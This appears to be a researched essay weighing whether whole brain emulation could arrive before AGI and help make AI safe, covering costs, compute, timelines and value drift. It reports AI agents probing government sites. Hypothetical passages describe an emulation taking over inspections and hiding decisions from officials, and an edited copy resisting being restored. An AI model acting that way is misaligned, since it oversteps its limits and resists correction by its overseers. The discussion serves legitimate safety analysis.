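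The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on small animals. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut it to about one cent. Most of the expense is human labour, which software has been replacing quickly. Many experts Schons consulted expect computers to handle proofreading in the near future. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying another approach, in which each neuron makes its own combination of proteins and so shows up in its own colour.

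They do not expect the same of recording. Taking 200 readings a second from every neuron in a human brain would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second. The largest optical recordings cover about a million neurons at 20 readings a second each, nearly a million times fewer in total. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and light scatters before it gets far into a large brain. That leaves inference from structure and chemistry, which Schons calls speculative and surprisingly neglected.

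The update rules are even harder to determine. Researchers can't examine a synapse in full detail and then examine it again a day later to see how it has changed, because the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. Existing models of learning reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in particular ways, but nobody knows whether those models also work for ordinary daily brain activity.

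The memo proposes growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and then destroying them at chosen moments to see what changed. With enough examples, researchers could work out how each type of neuron, in a given state, responds to inputs over time. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number is closer to what is needed. A million may be enough if each cell type follows its own rules independently, but researchers might need far more if the rules depend heavily on what surrounding cells are doing. Much of this cost might not recur for each new person, because most differences between people probably lie in their wiring rather than in these rules.

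Small errors in the rules could matter a great deal. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests moment-to-moment thinking is fairly robust. Learning seems more fragile, since a common sedative or lack of sleep can stop people from forming memories properly. The memo's author therefore expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to resemble someone on a long course of drugs, who is recognisable but has an altered personality.

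### Dates for emulation and for AI

In the Asimov Press essay, Schons says he thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he suggests that the first convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. He calls these numbers optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the work could take another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 for the human, which extends his range for a human emulation to the end of the century.

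Even then, Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it would not be a copy of any one person. A faithful copy of one engineer, with her memories and her habits of caution, would come later. The memo's author suspects that the dates refer to a frozen model, although that would fall short of Schons's standard for an emulation. The arguments about trusted people keeping pace with AI depend on emulating a particular person who can still learn, and the essay gives no date for that.

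AI could help with some of this. Schons doubts that it will shorten the schedule dramatically, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Although tracing software can improve quickly, a chemical still takes hours to soak into a piece of brain.

The LessWrong memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Progress could be faster, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, systems that can do a day's work now would be able to handle projects of one to two working years in three years' time. Human ability includes more than completing long tasks, and the trend may slow, but even much slower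 progress would keep AI far ahead of emulation.

Forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute are much more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. The survey's definition of AGI was also demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

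On the cautious forecast, AGI arrives at about the same time as Schons's first human emulation. But Schons's date is an optimistic estimate that depends on earlier successes and could slip by half a century, while the survey's date is the middle of a range of opinion. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. So AGI would probably come first even on the cautious forecast, though this is much less certain than on the fast one. Emulation has the best chance of coming first if AGI takes until late in the century or never arrives.

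### The delay after AGI

If AGI comes first, it might solve the remaining problems of emulation almost at once. The memo argues against this, on the grounds that someone would still have to do the physical work, much of it in sequence.

Researchers would first have to learn the update rules, which the author expects to take three to twelve months. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before experiments can begin, and researchers would need at least two batches, one to work out the rules and another to check them. They would then scan a mouse, run the emulation and compare it with real mice, which might take two to four months. Scanning and reconstructing the human brain would take another two to four months.

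More workers could shorten each step but couldn't do them all at once. Researchers can't learn much from a mouse emulation until they have at least a first version of the rules. They shouldn't scan a person until they have used the mouse emulation to confirm that they are collecting the right information, because the scan will destroy the person's brain.

The shortest times for these steps add up to seven months and the longest to twenty, although the author gives "roughly 6 months" as the most optimistic total. The author thinks more than a year is realistic, and that careful researchers would also want to test the method on monkeys. Proving that an emulation stays faithful over long periods could take longer than building it, because testers would have to wait for slow changes to appear.

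Even the short schedule would require 64,000 fast microscopes to finish the imaging in three months, if a human scan takes 16,000 microscope-years. Nobody makes the right kind in anything close to that number, and the author assumes that about $10 billion of equipment would be ready when the scan began. The author also assumes an AI good enough to remove nearly every non-physical obstacle. An AI that had only just reached human level would probably need longer.

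However, a superintelligence might avoid the slow steps by simulating the molecules in a synapse well enough to replace most experiments on living neurons. The author accepts this possibility but still expects that at least one batch of real neurons would be needed to check the results. A different scanning method seems less likely. A scan has to extract petabytes of detail from more than a litre of tissue, and no known signal could carry that much out of a living brain without harming it, though the author admits not having looked very hard for alternatives. The figure of a year is therefore much better supported as an estimate for methods people already understand than as a limit on what a superintelligence could do.

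If AGI arrived a year before the first brain emulation, people would have to make the first decisions about AGI without help from emulations. AI could also advance a lot in that year, even if a year is a short time in neuroscience. The emulation would then have to compete with the improved AI systems, and at first it would be very expensive to run.

### What could reverse the order

A long halt in AI development would give emulation time to catch up. On Schons's dates, a halt starting now would have to last more than twenty years. It would also have to exempt the AI tools that emulation researchers depend on to trace neurons, or it would slow emulation too. Governments might instead stop at an early form of AGI and use it to develop emulation. The memo's author considers this the most favourable case for emulation, but puts the chance that world politics would permit such a moratorium at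 only 10 per cent, even assuming emulations would be useful.

More funding could narrow the gap if it came early enough. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and the memo estimates funding specifically for it at the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Spending hundreds of billions, as companies now do on AI, would bring emulation sooner. Smaller sums would help much less, since laboratories need years to hire and train people. The author expects almost no benefit from extra funding if AGI is less than five years away, and estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would shorten the delay between AGI and brain emulation by about nine days. Funding could also backfire if AI developers used the discoveries.

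The biology might also be simpler than researchers fear. If very simple model neurons reproduce the behaviour of fish and flies over long periods, laboratories will have less to measure in human tissue. But experiments on these animals could also show that the problem is harder than they fear. Schons mentions that modelling a single neuron accurately might require hundreds of molecular labels, and each extra round of staining would add to the time and cost of a scan. Experiments on small animals could settle much of this within a decade, well before anyone has to decide whether to scan a person.

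Finally, a company could appear to emulate a human brain before anyone builds AGI by lowering the standard for emulation. It might run a frozen model of an average human brain for a few seconds and announce the first human emulation. Some looser definitions would support the claim, but such a model could not do what people hope an uploaded human would do.

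## Could emulated people keep up with AI, and at what cost?

The first human emulation will probably arrive after AGI, but it could still help if people had important decisions to make about AI. The usual plan is to scan a few trusted people, such as careful safety researchers, and run many fast copies of them. Some copies would work on aligning AI systems, and others would supervise AI systems whose work had become too fast or extensive for biological people to check.

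Supporters expect emulation to reduce the risk from AI in several ways. A developer who wants a person to approve every risky step an AI system takes has to pay that person and wait for an answer, so skipping the check is tempting. Cheap, fast emulations would make checking easier. Copying and speeding up some people would also narrow the gap in power between people and AI systems. Because emulations could do some of the work that companies want from AI, investors might put less money into AI, which would leave more time to make it safe. A society with emulations would also have to defend its computers against fast-thinking criminals and stop people from secretly running stolen copies, and the same defences would help against hostile AI.

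Salamon also argues that faster chips let AI experiments run faster, which gives biological researchers less time to notice that one is going wrong. Emulated researchers would speed up along with the chips, so to them the experiments would seem no faster than before.

Some of these benefits could backfire. Fast digital workers would grow the economy, and a larger economy could spend more on AI even if AI received a smaller share. But most of the benefits depend on emulations being cheap and fast, and on current estimates they would be neither.

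### What an hour of emulation would cost

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* works out a price. It starts from a model in the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues that divides each neuron into five compartments and includes brief changes in the strength of synapses. For every second of brain time, the computer updates 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times. Each synapse takes about eight arithmetic operations per update, so the synapses alone require:

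170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

The neurons add only about 2 per cent. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind that a brain model needs. It is much faster at the large, regular multiplications inside AI models, but the brain's wiring is too irregular to use that extra speed. Dividing the operations the brain model needs each second by 67 trillion gives about 209,000 chips.

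This figure is for a frozen model, and adding the lasting changes that allow learning roughly doubles the arithmetic. But most of the arithmetic is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9 per cent of updates no pulse has arrived at the synapse. A better program would update each synapse only when a pulse arrived, calculating in one step how it had changed since the last one. By the memo's estimate, this would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times more efficient, after allowing for how badly these chips handle scattered updates. Storing numbers less precisely doubles the speed again. A learning emulation would then need about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or roughly 5,000 chips.

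But those chips wouldn't have enough memory to hold the brain. An idle synapse needs no arithmetic, but the computer still has to store its strength, its connections and the traces of recent activity that determine how it will change. A whole brain would take about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the emulation would need around 40,000 H100s, and most of their capacity for arithmetic would go unused.

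The memo's central estimate is lower, at 20,000 chips, because it assumes that engineers can delete the weakest synapses and reduce the total to about two petabytes. Nobody has shown that this works in a detailed brain simulation. It could also harm a project meant to preserve a particular person, since some of those synapses may hold memories or habits. If the numbers that control learning have to stay at full precision, the total without deletion rises to 4.5 petabytes, or about 56,000 chips. The 20,000 estimate is therefore optimistic for this model on these chips. A purpose-built machine with more memory per processor might be cheaper.

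Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour. The memo compares this with a senior professional who charges $200 an hour. An emulation running at normal speed would cost 200 times as much. If it ran five times faster on the same hardware, each hour of work would cost $8,000, still 40 times the professional's rate. A working year of 2,000 hours at normal speed would cost $80 million.

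The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy needs 8 to 16 chips. Chip supply would also limit the number of emulations. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have computing power equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of that would run 50 emulations, which at five times normal speed would do as much thinking as 250 people.

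### Why the speed-up stops at about five

The computer advances the brain model in steps of 100 microseconds. All the chips have to finish a step and exchange results before any of them can start the next, because a neuron on one chip may just have received a pulse from a neuron on another. They have 100 microseconds for each step at normal speed, but only 20 at five times that speed.

In the 20,000-chip machine, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At a speed-up of five, each step must finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for processing pulses and sending messages. At a speed-up of ten, the step must finish in 10 microseconds, less than the update alone takes.

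More chips would help up to a point. Spreading the neurons over 40,000 chips would halve the time for each update, so a speed-up of ten might become possible at $80,000 an hour. An hour of the emulation's thinking would still cost $8,000. The limit of five therefore depends on the size of the machine. But at a speed-up of 100, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, and adding chips wouldn't shorten the round trip.

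Salamon considers speed-ups of 100 or 1,000 times if there is plenty of hardware. Her argument that the leader of the AI race could use emulations to gain thousands of years of thinking time depends on the higher figure. A year of thinking takes about nine hours at 1,000 times normal speed and ten weeks at five times.

Even running at normal speed is a projection. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120 of real time, so an hour of brain activity would have taken five days. No one has published a test of the memo's more efficient method on anything close to 20,000 chips, and passing pulses between that many chips could take longer than the memo's author assumes.

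### If a brain needs much less computing

Other estimates of the brain's computing power are far lower. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Carlsmith found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. At 10¹⁵, the arithmetic would take about 15 H100s and cost $30 an hour, well below the professional's fee. At 10¹⁷, it would cost about $3,000 an hour.

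But Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to match what a typical brain can do, not to emulate one. He compares his method to studying an old steel bridge to work out how many bricks would be enough for a new one, which has to cross the river but doesn't have to copy the old bridge. His figure sets aside whether the program continues a particular person's life, so a purpose-built AI with no human memories could meet his standard.

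He also assumed that the computer would have enough memory. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes, or about one byte for every 140 synapses. If the program still has to store each synapse separately, reducing the arithmetic to 10¹⁵ doesn't reduce the number of chips, because memory already determines it. To match the professional's price at normal speed, engineers would have to compress the emulation from two petabytes to eight terabytes so that it fits on 100 chips. Nobody knows whether they could do this without losing the person.

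The cost could also be much higher than the memo estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Carlsmith quotes estimates that the levels of detail favoured by most participants in the 2007 workshop would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. The top of that range is about 700,000 times the memo's starting figure. These figures exclude the computing needed to fit a model to experimental data.

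### What distillation could save and what it could lose

Distilling the emulation into a smaller network is the most obvious way to reduce the computing power it needs. How well this works depends largely on what the trainers can record. If the brain divides neatly into regions, they could train a separate small network to reproduce each region's activity, and every second of emulation would supply a huge amount of data. If they can use only what the emulation says and does, they would get far less information per second and have to run the emulation for much longer.

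The memo's author guesses that engineers could distil the next few seconds of a person's behaviour into a network at a reasonable cost. Long-term behaviour is harder because beliefs and loyalties develop over months and years, and the trainers may need to run the full emulation through that much experience to learn how. At a speed-up of five, one year of experience would take 73 days and cost about $70 million. That run would show only one way the year could have gone, and a network meant to replace the person would need examples of many.

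A trainer could avoid most of this expense by using short conversations and assuming that the person's character stays the same. But like the distilled Ruth, the resulting copy could fail in situations missing from its training, such as a year of isolation or flattery, and a supervisor has to remain trustworthy for the whole job. Producing the training data also raises a moral problem, because it could mean making a possibly conscious person live through years of staged experience.

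Even successful distillation might not make emulations competitive. Evolution built the human brain out of slow cells with a limited energy supply, and much of what it does, such as controlling the body, is irrelevant to office work. A faithful smaller copy would keep many of these inefficiencies, whereas AI developers can leave them out. The memo therefore argues that an emulation's usefulness has to come from being a particular person or having human values. Three proposed uses depend on those qualities.

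### Employing trusted people

Copying trusted people is the most common proposal, and also the one the cost estimates weaken most. Fifty emulations couldn't supervise the world's AI systems, and biological people would do the same work for a small fraction of the price. Scanning would also kill the volunteer, at least temporarily. The memo's author warns that an inaccurate emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane", and doubts that even a perfect one would deserve more trust than a well-tested AI. Developers can see much more inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have put far more work into aligning and testing it. Nobody knows how a decent person would behave as one of many copies in a data centre.

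The best reply is to run only a few emulations. A government might want a particular person's judgement on a few decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous AI system, and $40,000 an hour is very little compared with the harm a bad decision could do. Salamon suggests testing an emulation repeatedly from the same starting point and then giving it a carefully defined role. Testers could offer it a hundred different bribes, restarting it each time so that it never learned it was being tested, which no employer can do with a biological person.

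That is a real advantage, but if there are only a few decisions, the government could consult the original person for $200 an hour, as long as nobody has scanned them yet. An emulation is worth its price only when the repeated tests matter a great deal, or when decisions come too quickly for one person but not for someone thinking five times faster. An AI system working 100 times faster than people would still be 20 times faster than its emulated supervisor.

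Voters might also accept supervision by emulated people more readily than supervision by AI. But the memo argues that biological supervisors with AI tools would reassure them about as much, at far lower cost.

### Turning a person into a superintelligence

A more ambitious plan needs only one successful emulation, so the hourly price matters less. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that an emulation might increase its own intelligence and then "somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone". It argues that the research is still net harmful because partial progress would probably help AI developers instead.

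The memo raises two objections to the plan itself. First, purpose-built AI would be ahead of the emulation and easier to improve, so everyone would have to stop improving it while the emulation caught up. Second, if an antidepressant can change someone's personality, making them far more intelligent could change it much more, and the effects would be hard to interpret in something as complex as a brain.

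Supporters can reply that the plan at least begins with human values. Engineers could make one small change at a time, compare each edited copy with the saved original, and stop well short of superintelligence. An emulation only slightly more capable than the best living researchers might find a better way to align AI. But values could drift even in small steps, and careful testing takes time, so this safer version of the plan would need AI development to stop for longer.

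### Studying human values

The least demanding proposal is to use an emulation as a working example of human values. Researchers would study how it makes moral decisions and use what they learned to align purpose-built AI. This would take only a few emulations, and their intelligence would not need to be enhanced.

The objection is that there are already easier ways to learn about human values. Language models have learned a great deal about them from human writing, and researchers can interview living people. One person can't represent everyone, so a fair sample would require scanning many brains, and scanning destroys the brain. Any useful discoveries about how brains form values would probably come from neuroscience done long before anyone had a complete emulation.

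However, an emulation would allow experiments that those sources cannot. Researchers could ask one person the same moral question a thousand times from the same saved state, changing a single fact each time, and see which facts affect the answer. A biological person would remember the earlier questions. A language model can also start afresh each time, but its answers reflect what it learned from many people's writing and from later training, not how one person's brain reaches a decision.

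Some supporters also want to know what people would value after thinking for much longer than a lifetime allows. This is the hardest thing to learn from an emulation. An emulation running five times faster than a biological brain would still need 20 years for a century of reflection, and researchers would have no biological person to compare the result with. Shorter experiments with emulations could add something new to the study of human values, but probably too late to influence the design of the first AGI.

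### The case that depends on a moratorium

All three uses have the same timing problem. If AI development continues freely, purpose-built systems will be far ahead by the time emulation works. The memo therefore argues that emulation would matter mainly under a global moratorium on AI development, which would give people time to build, test and use emulations before more powerful AI arrived.

The author gives a moratorium a 10 per cent chance if emulations would be useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that nobody could get more cheaply. The author also puts the chance that they would be useful at only 10 per cent, so the chance of both is 1 per cent.

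The nine days that $100 million of early funding might save would matter only if the moratorium would otherwise collapse just before emulations were ready. If it is stable, emulations will arrive anyway, and if it is very fragile, it will fail long before they do. Suppose the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months, and funding makes it arrive Δ months sooner. The chance that the extra speed matters is roughly:

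h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is highest when h equals 1/T. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months (nine days), the maximum is about 0.9 per cent. The author uses 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. If having emulations in time would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, spending the $100 million reduces the overall risk by about three in a million.

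The weakest numbers are the two chances of 10 per cent and the benefit of 10 percentage points, which are judgements with no data behind them. The answer changes in proportion to each, so raising both chances to 30 per cent would make it nine times higher. The assumption that the monthly risk is constant is also doubtful, because a moratorium might become more secure as inspectors gained experience, or more fragile as the chips needed to break it became cheaper. The estimate also leaves out any harm from emulations and any benefit after superintelligence arrives.

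A moratorium on training new AI models would also free up chips, which might then cost less to rent. Half of the computing power forecast for the end of 2027 could run 2,500 emulations, though existing AI systems would still be cheaper for most work. But a single emulation needs 20,000 H100s, which can also train a powerful AI model, so inspectors would be watching for computers of that size. Governments would have to exempt emulation projects and then check that nobody was using one to hide AI training.

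Events in 2026 suggest that AI companies will sometimes stop, but not for long enough to help emulation. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) reported a broader pause, which the company said would last until it was confident of having additional safeguards. In the same month, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for coordination across the industry and between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim. But Anthropic committed only to bringing in outside evaluators on its own, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to another Associated Press report. A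 company can pause alone to repair its safeguards, but emulation would need a moratorium that binds every serious competitor for a year or more.

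## Would an emulation keep human values as it became smarter?

Even if governments halted AI development for long enough, emulated people would reduce the danger only if they still cared about roughly what the originals cared about. Emulation is attractive as a route to greater intelligence because a mind might become far more capable than any person while keeping its human motives.

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, discussed three reasons for this hope in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: people already understand human minds, an emulation would inherit human values, and the transition to machine intelligence might be slower. He was not convinced by any of them. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists his objections to each.

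### Three reasons to expect a safer mind

People predict one another partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and they do it well enough to run banks and hospitals together. Mineault and colleagues note that this should work in both directions, so supervisors could predict an emulation and it could understand them. Someone who asked Ruth, the bridge engineer, for a safe design would not have to define "safe". This advantage is smaller than it was in 2014, because language models now interpret everyday instructions well too.

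The advantage also shrinks as the emulation changes. Imagining yourself in someone's place works because the two minds are alike, so Bostrom expected people to find it much harder to predict how a modified emulation would behave. Ruth's colleagues can predict that she will refuse to rush an approval even though they know nothing about her neurons, but because they know nothing about her neurons, they can't predict what will happen when an engineer alters them. Bostrom also objected that designers could build an AI to be easy to understand. Developers have mostly not done so, since they train language models first and study them afterwards.

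The most important claim is that an emulation would inherit human values, and whether it does depends on how accurate the copy is. Bostrom pointed out that reproducing a person's values may take a closer copy than reproducing their ability to do a job. A company that sells engineering work could stop improving its emulation of an engineer once the calculations were correct, well before it had captured whatever makes her refuse unsafe deadlines.

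A perfect copy of a person would inherit the person's faults. Mineault and colleagues list war, systematic bias and favouritism towards family and political allies among the human habits that make people a doubtful model for safe AI. They add that mental shortcuts leave people open to manipulation. Choosing an exemplary person to copy would help, but they warn that even a copy of Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values, and that great intelligence does not guarantee ethical behaviour. Human motives are therefore not enough, because the copied person's motives would also have to remain decent when combined with far greater ability.

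The transition might be slower for several reasons. One is that emulation requires huge investments in scanning equipment, which outsiders could see coming, whereas a single insight could suddenly accelerate AI. *Superintelligence 27* adds that emulations might be inefficient programs, or might be faster and more numerous than people without being better thinkers.

Efficiency affects hardware overhang, the existing computing power that could run many emulations as soon as the first one works. At 20,000 chips each, all the computing power forecast for the end of 2027 could run at most 5,000 emulations. If engineers compressed an emulation to fit on 100 chips, the same hardware could run a million. Progress could also be abrupt because an emulation that lacks one essential part may hardly work at all, so the last discovery could turn a failure into a working mind. Mineault and colleagues add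 that rough early simulations might help researchers build the next ones faster.

A slower transition is not clearly better. It would give people more time to correct mistakes, but Bostrom thought it would also make power more likely to end up divided among many groups, which he considered a bad sign. If emulations arrived first, there might also be a second transition when someone built AI. Bostrom expected the second transition to be less explosive because emulations would already be fast and numerous, and minds closer to the new AI in ability would probably find it easier to control. He concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear. If AGI arrives before emulation, as now seems likely, most of this case for emulation disappears, because the dangerous transition will already have begun.

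Despite these doubts, specialists at a workshop identified emulation as potentially the most useful neuroscience approach to AI safety, though also the least technically feasible, Mineault and colleagues report. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the organisers' account, describes a general trend in which the approaches with the most to offer were the least feasible and would take longest. Sixteen researchers and specialists spent two hours comparing six types of approach, including studies of how people form values and brain-computer interfaces that would give AI systems feedback. They split into groups of their own choosing, and each group ranked all six on one measure.

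The organisers call these results preliminary, and two hours is not long. A more serious limit is that participants ranked each approach's usefulness assuming it would succeed. Their ranking is therefore an opinion about how much a working emulation would help, and is no evidence that an emulation would keep its values. It might not keep them because the copy was inaccurate, because enhancement changed it, or because a faithful copy became dangerous in its new circumstances.

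### If the copy is wrong

Small molecular changes can alter how people think, feel and remember. SSRI antidepressants slow the removal of the chemical messenger serotonin and change how people process emotion. Researchers have linked a single altered building block in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down the messenger dopamine, to small but measurable differences in how people think. Lack of sleep interferes with the production of proteins that help store memories. A wiring map made an hour after any of these changes might look the same as one made before.

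A patient who takes a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, before a medical procedure may follow instructions and answer questions sensibly, then remember none of it the next day. An emulation with a similar fault could still do well in an interview.

Personality can change without values changing, however. Most people who take antidepressants keep their loyalties and their sense of right and wrong. If errors in an emulation had similar effects, the result might be a somewhat different person whom others could still trust. But if an error caused patterns of activity that no living brain can produce, medicine would offer no guide to the emulation's behaviour.

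A scan could easily miss some of the molecules that matter. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, explains why in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion with Anders Sandberg and others of a plan to upload people before 2040. He starts with the standard argument for ignoring most of the brain's chemistry:

1. People can react within a fraction of a second, so single neurons must respond faster still.
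2. In that time, chemicals can't diffuse much further than the tiny gap at a synapse.
3. Any other signal that contributes to thought must therefore be electrical.
4. In brain tissue, voltages exist only across membranes.
5. So a model needs to include only synapses and membranes.

Dalrymple thinks a map of the shapes and connections is not enough, though many people assume it is. His reason is that membranes contain many kinds of protein, and he thinks at least dozens of them process signals in importantly different ways. He put the chance that these proteins would hold up the project at about 70 per cent, and the chance that glia, the brain cells that are not neurons, would do so at about 30 per cent.

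The argument from speed is also weaker for values than for reactions, because chemistry too slow to affect what someone says next can still affect what they learn from the conversation and whether they trust the other person a month later. Another participant in the discussion mentions evidence that glia influence how synapses change. Mineault and colleagues say the rules of learning are perhaps the most important thing that a connectome leaves out.

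An error in those rules could make an emulation less careful without making it cruel. Suppose the emulated Ruth learns slightly less from bad outcomes than the original. At first she dreads rushing an approval as much as ever, because that memory is in her wiring. But each time she takes a small shortcut and nothing goes wrong, the dread fades a little, and each near miss restores less of it than it should. The change would be too gradual for anyone to identify the day it happened, but after some years she might approve designs that the biological Ruth would still refuse.

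Using machine learning to fill gaps in the scan would make such errors harder to notice. One participant in the moonshot discussion fears that researchers would endlessly adjust the numbers until a bad model fit the data very well, because biological systems are so flexible.

### If enhancement changes the mind

Now suppose the copy is perfect and people try to make it smarter by trial and error. They could use the kind of selection Shulman described, but with edited copies instead of differently taught ones. The best-scoring copy in each round would become the template for the next.

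If emulations are selected by their scores on an intelligence test, traits that lower the score will tend to disappear, and traits that don't affect it can change without anyone noticing.

Experimenters make 1,000 altered copies of Ruth. Most are impaired, but 50 score higher than she does. Of those 50, 40 still care about other people as she does, and 10 don't. If caring has no effect on the score, any of the 50 is equally likely to come top, so there is an 80 per cent chance that the winner still cares. The experimenters then start again from the winner, with the same odds. If a line of copies that stops caring never starts again, the chance that the template still cares after n rounds is:

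0.8ⁿ

This is 51 per cent after three rounds and 11 per cent after ten, although nobody was selecting against concern for others.

The odds are worse if indifference helps a copy come top. Suppose an indifferent copy is twice as likely as a caring one to do so, because it spends no time worrying about anyone else. The chance of choosing a caring copy is then 40 ÷ (40 + 2 × 10), or 67 per cent, in each round, and the chance of choosing one in all ten rounds is less than 2 per cent.

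Testing for values as well as intelligence would help a great deal. If caring has no effect on the intelligence score and a second test catches nine of the ten indifferent copies, the experimenters choose among 40 caring copies and one indifferent one. The chance that the template still cares is then 93 per cent after three rounds and 78 per cent after ten. But these figures hold only if the test stays that accurate. Any indifferent copy that passes has some feature the test can't detect, and copies made from it would probably share that feature. Smarter copies would also be better at working out what the examiners wanted to hear.

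Real values would probably change by degrees, and no data exist on how often an edit would damage them. If concern for others depends on many parts of the brain working together, a single edit may rarely remove it without also causing obvious impairment, and the losses would be much smaller than in the example. If it depends on a few delicate systems, the losses could be larger.

Greater intelligence might offer some protection. An improved Ruth might eventually understand her own mind well enough to suggest safer changes, and long gaps between rounds would give her time to do so. The experimenters could also limit the drift by stopping well short of superintelligence. Either approach would be slower than continuing at full speed, so competition could make it hard to stick to.

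Choosing whom to scan is also a form of selection. Early scanning would destroy the brain, so the first volunteers would tend to be people who accept extreme risks. Most edits do harm, so an emulation that experimented on copies of itself would have to tolerate producing many damaged ones. Neither requirement favours cautious people. Laboratories could avoid relying on risk-takers by scanning people who had arranged to have their brains preserved after death, but somebody would still have to agree to the experiments. But many people who are now enthusiastic about uploading also worry about AI safety, so some volunteers might be unusually careful about changing their own values.

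### If the copy is right

A faithful copy could also become dangerous without any error or enhancement. Ruth has behaved well in a life with colleagues, clients, a family and a body that needs rest, and some of her good behaviour may depend on those conditions. Mineault and colleagues compare the problem to identical twins, who have the same genes but can lead very different lives.

Running faster than everyone else would isolate an emulation. At five times normal speed, a friend's reply that took a day would feel as if it had taken five. At a thousand times, an hour's wait would feel like nearly six weeks. The emulation could pause while it waited, but it would then lose much of the extra thinking time that was the reason for speeding it up. Other emulations could keep it company, but a group of 20 would cost $800,000 an hour. If the group's members mostly talked to each other, they might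 also come to share views that nobody outside would accept, and copies of a single person would be even less likely to challenge one another.

Power could change a person's behaviour more than loneliness could. The plan to scan trusted people would put them in charge of some of the most dangerous decisions anyone has to make. A human official depends on other people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. An emulation that could use copies of itself as workers would need much less cooperation, so it would be harder to stop.

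Ruth might misuse that power because of the quality that made people trust her. Suppose she controls which AI systems companies are allowed to run. A footbridge she once approved in a hurry collapsed, and she is sure that others will be careless too. So she takes over the companies' inspections, then their laboratories, and then stops telling elected officials about decisions they might reverse. She believes each step prevents another disaster. Her values haven't changed, and engineers who compared the emulation with the original brain would find nothing wrong, because the original Ruth might have done the same with the same power.

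Some people have held great power and given it up voluntarily, and organisers could look for such people when choosing whom to scan. But very few candidates will have held power comparable to that of a fast emulation with many copies, so even a long and honourable career would be limited evidence of how they would behave with that much power.

### A flawed human or an unknown AI

Mineault and colleagues point out that emulations need only be safer than other routes to AGI to be an improvement. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser similarly suggests that an upload might plausibly come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model. No human's alignment is guaranteed, but the comparison is reasonable because people know much more about Ruth's motives than about those of a new AI system.

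The consequences of failure might also be less extreme. An AI whose goals left no place for people might cause human extinction. An emulation whose values had partly drifted might still want humanity to survive, even if it created a world that most people would dislike. However, human motives include spite and cruelty, which an indifferent AI might lack, so a corrupted emulation could do things worse than extinction. This seems less likely than a merely disappointing future.

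This reply applies only when emulations are compared with purpose-built AI. The advantage could shrink as developers learn more about what motivates their systems, and with every edit to the emulation.

Supporters can answer that engineers could test each small change and undo any that went wrong. But someone must still have the power to undo it, and an edited Ruth may object that restoring the older version would end her life.

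Checking whether a small change went wrong would also be expensive, at about $70 million for each year that a copy experiences. The engineers would need to run an unedited copy through a similar year to separate the effects of the edit from ordinary ageing. One pair would not be enough, because even two unedited copies would gradually become different. Testing one edit over one year with ten edited and ten unedited copies would cost $1.4 billion.

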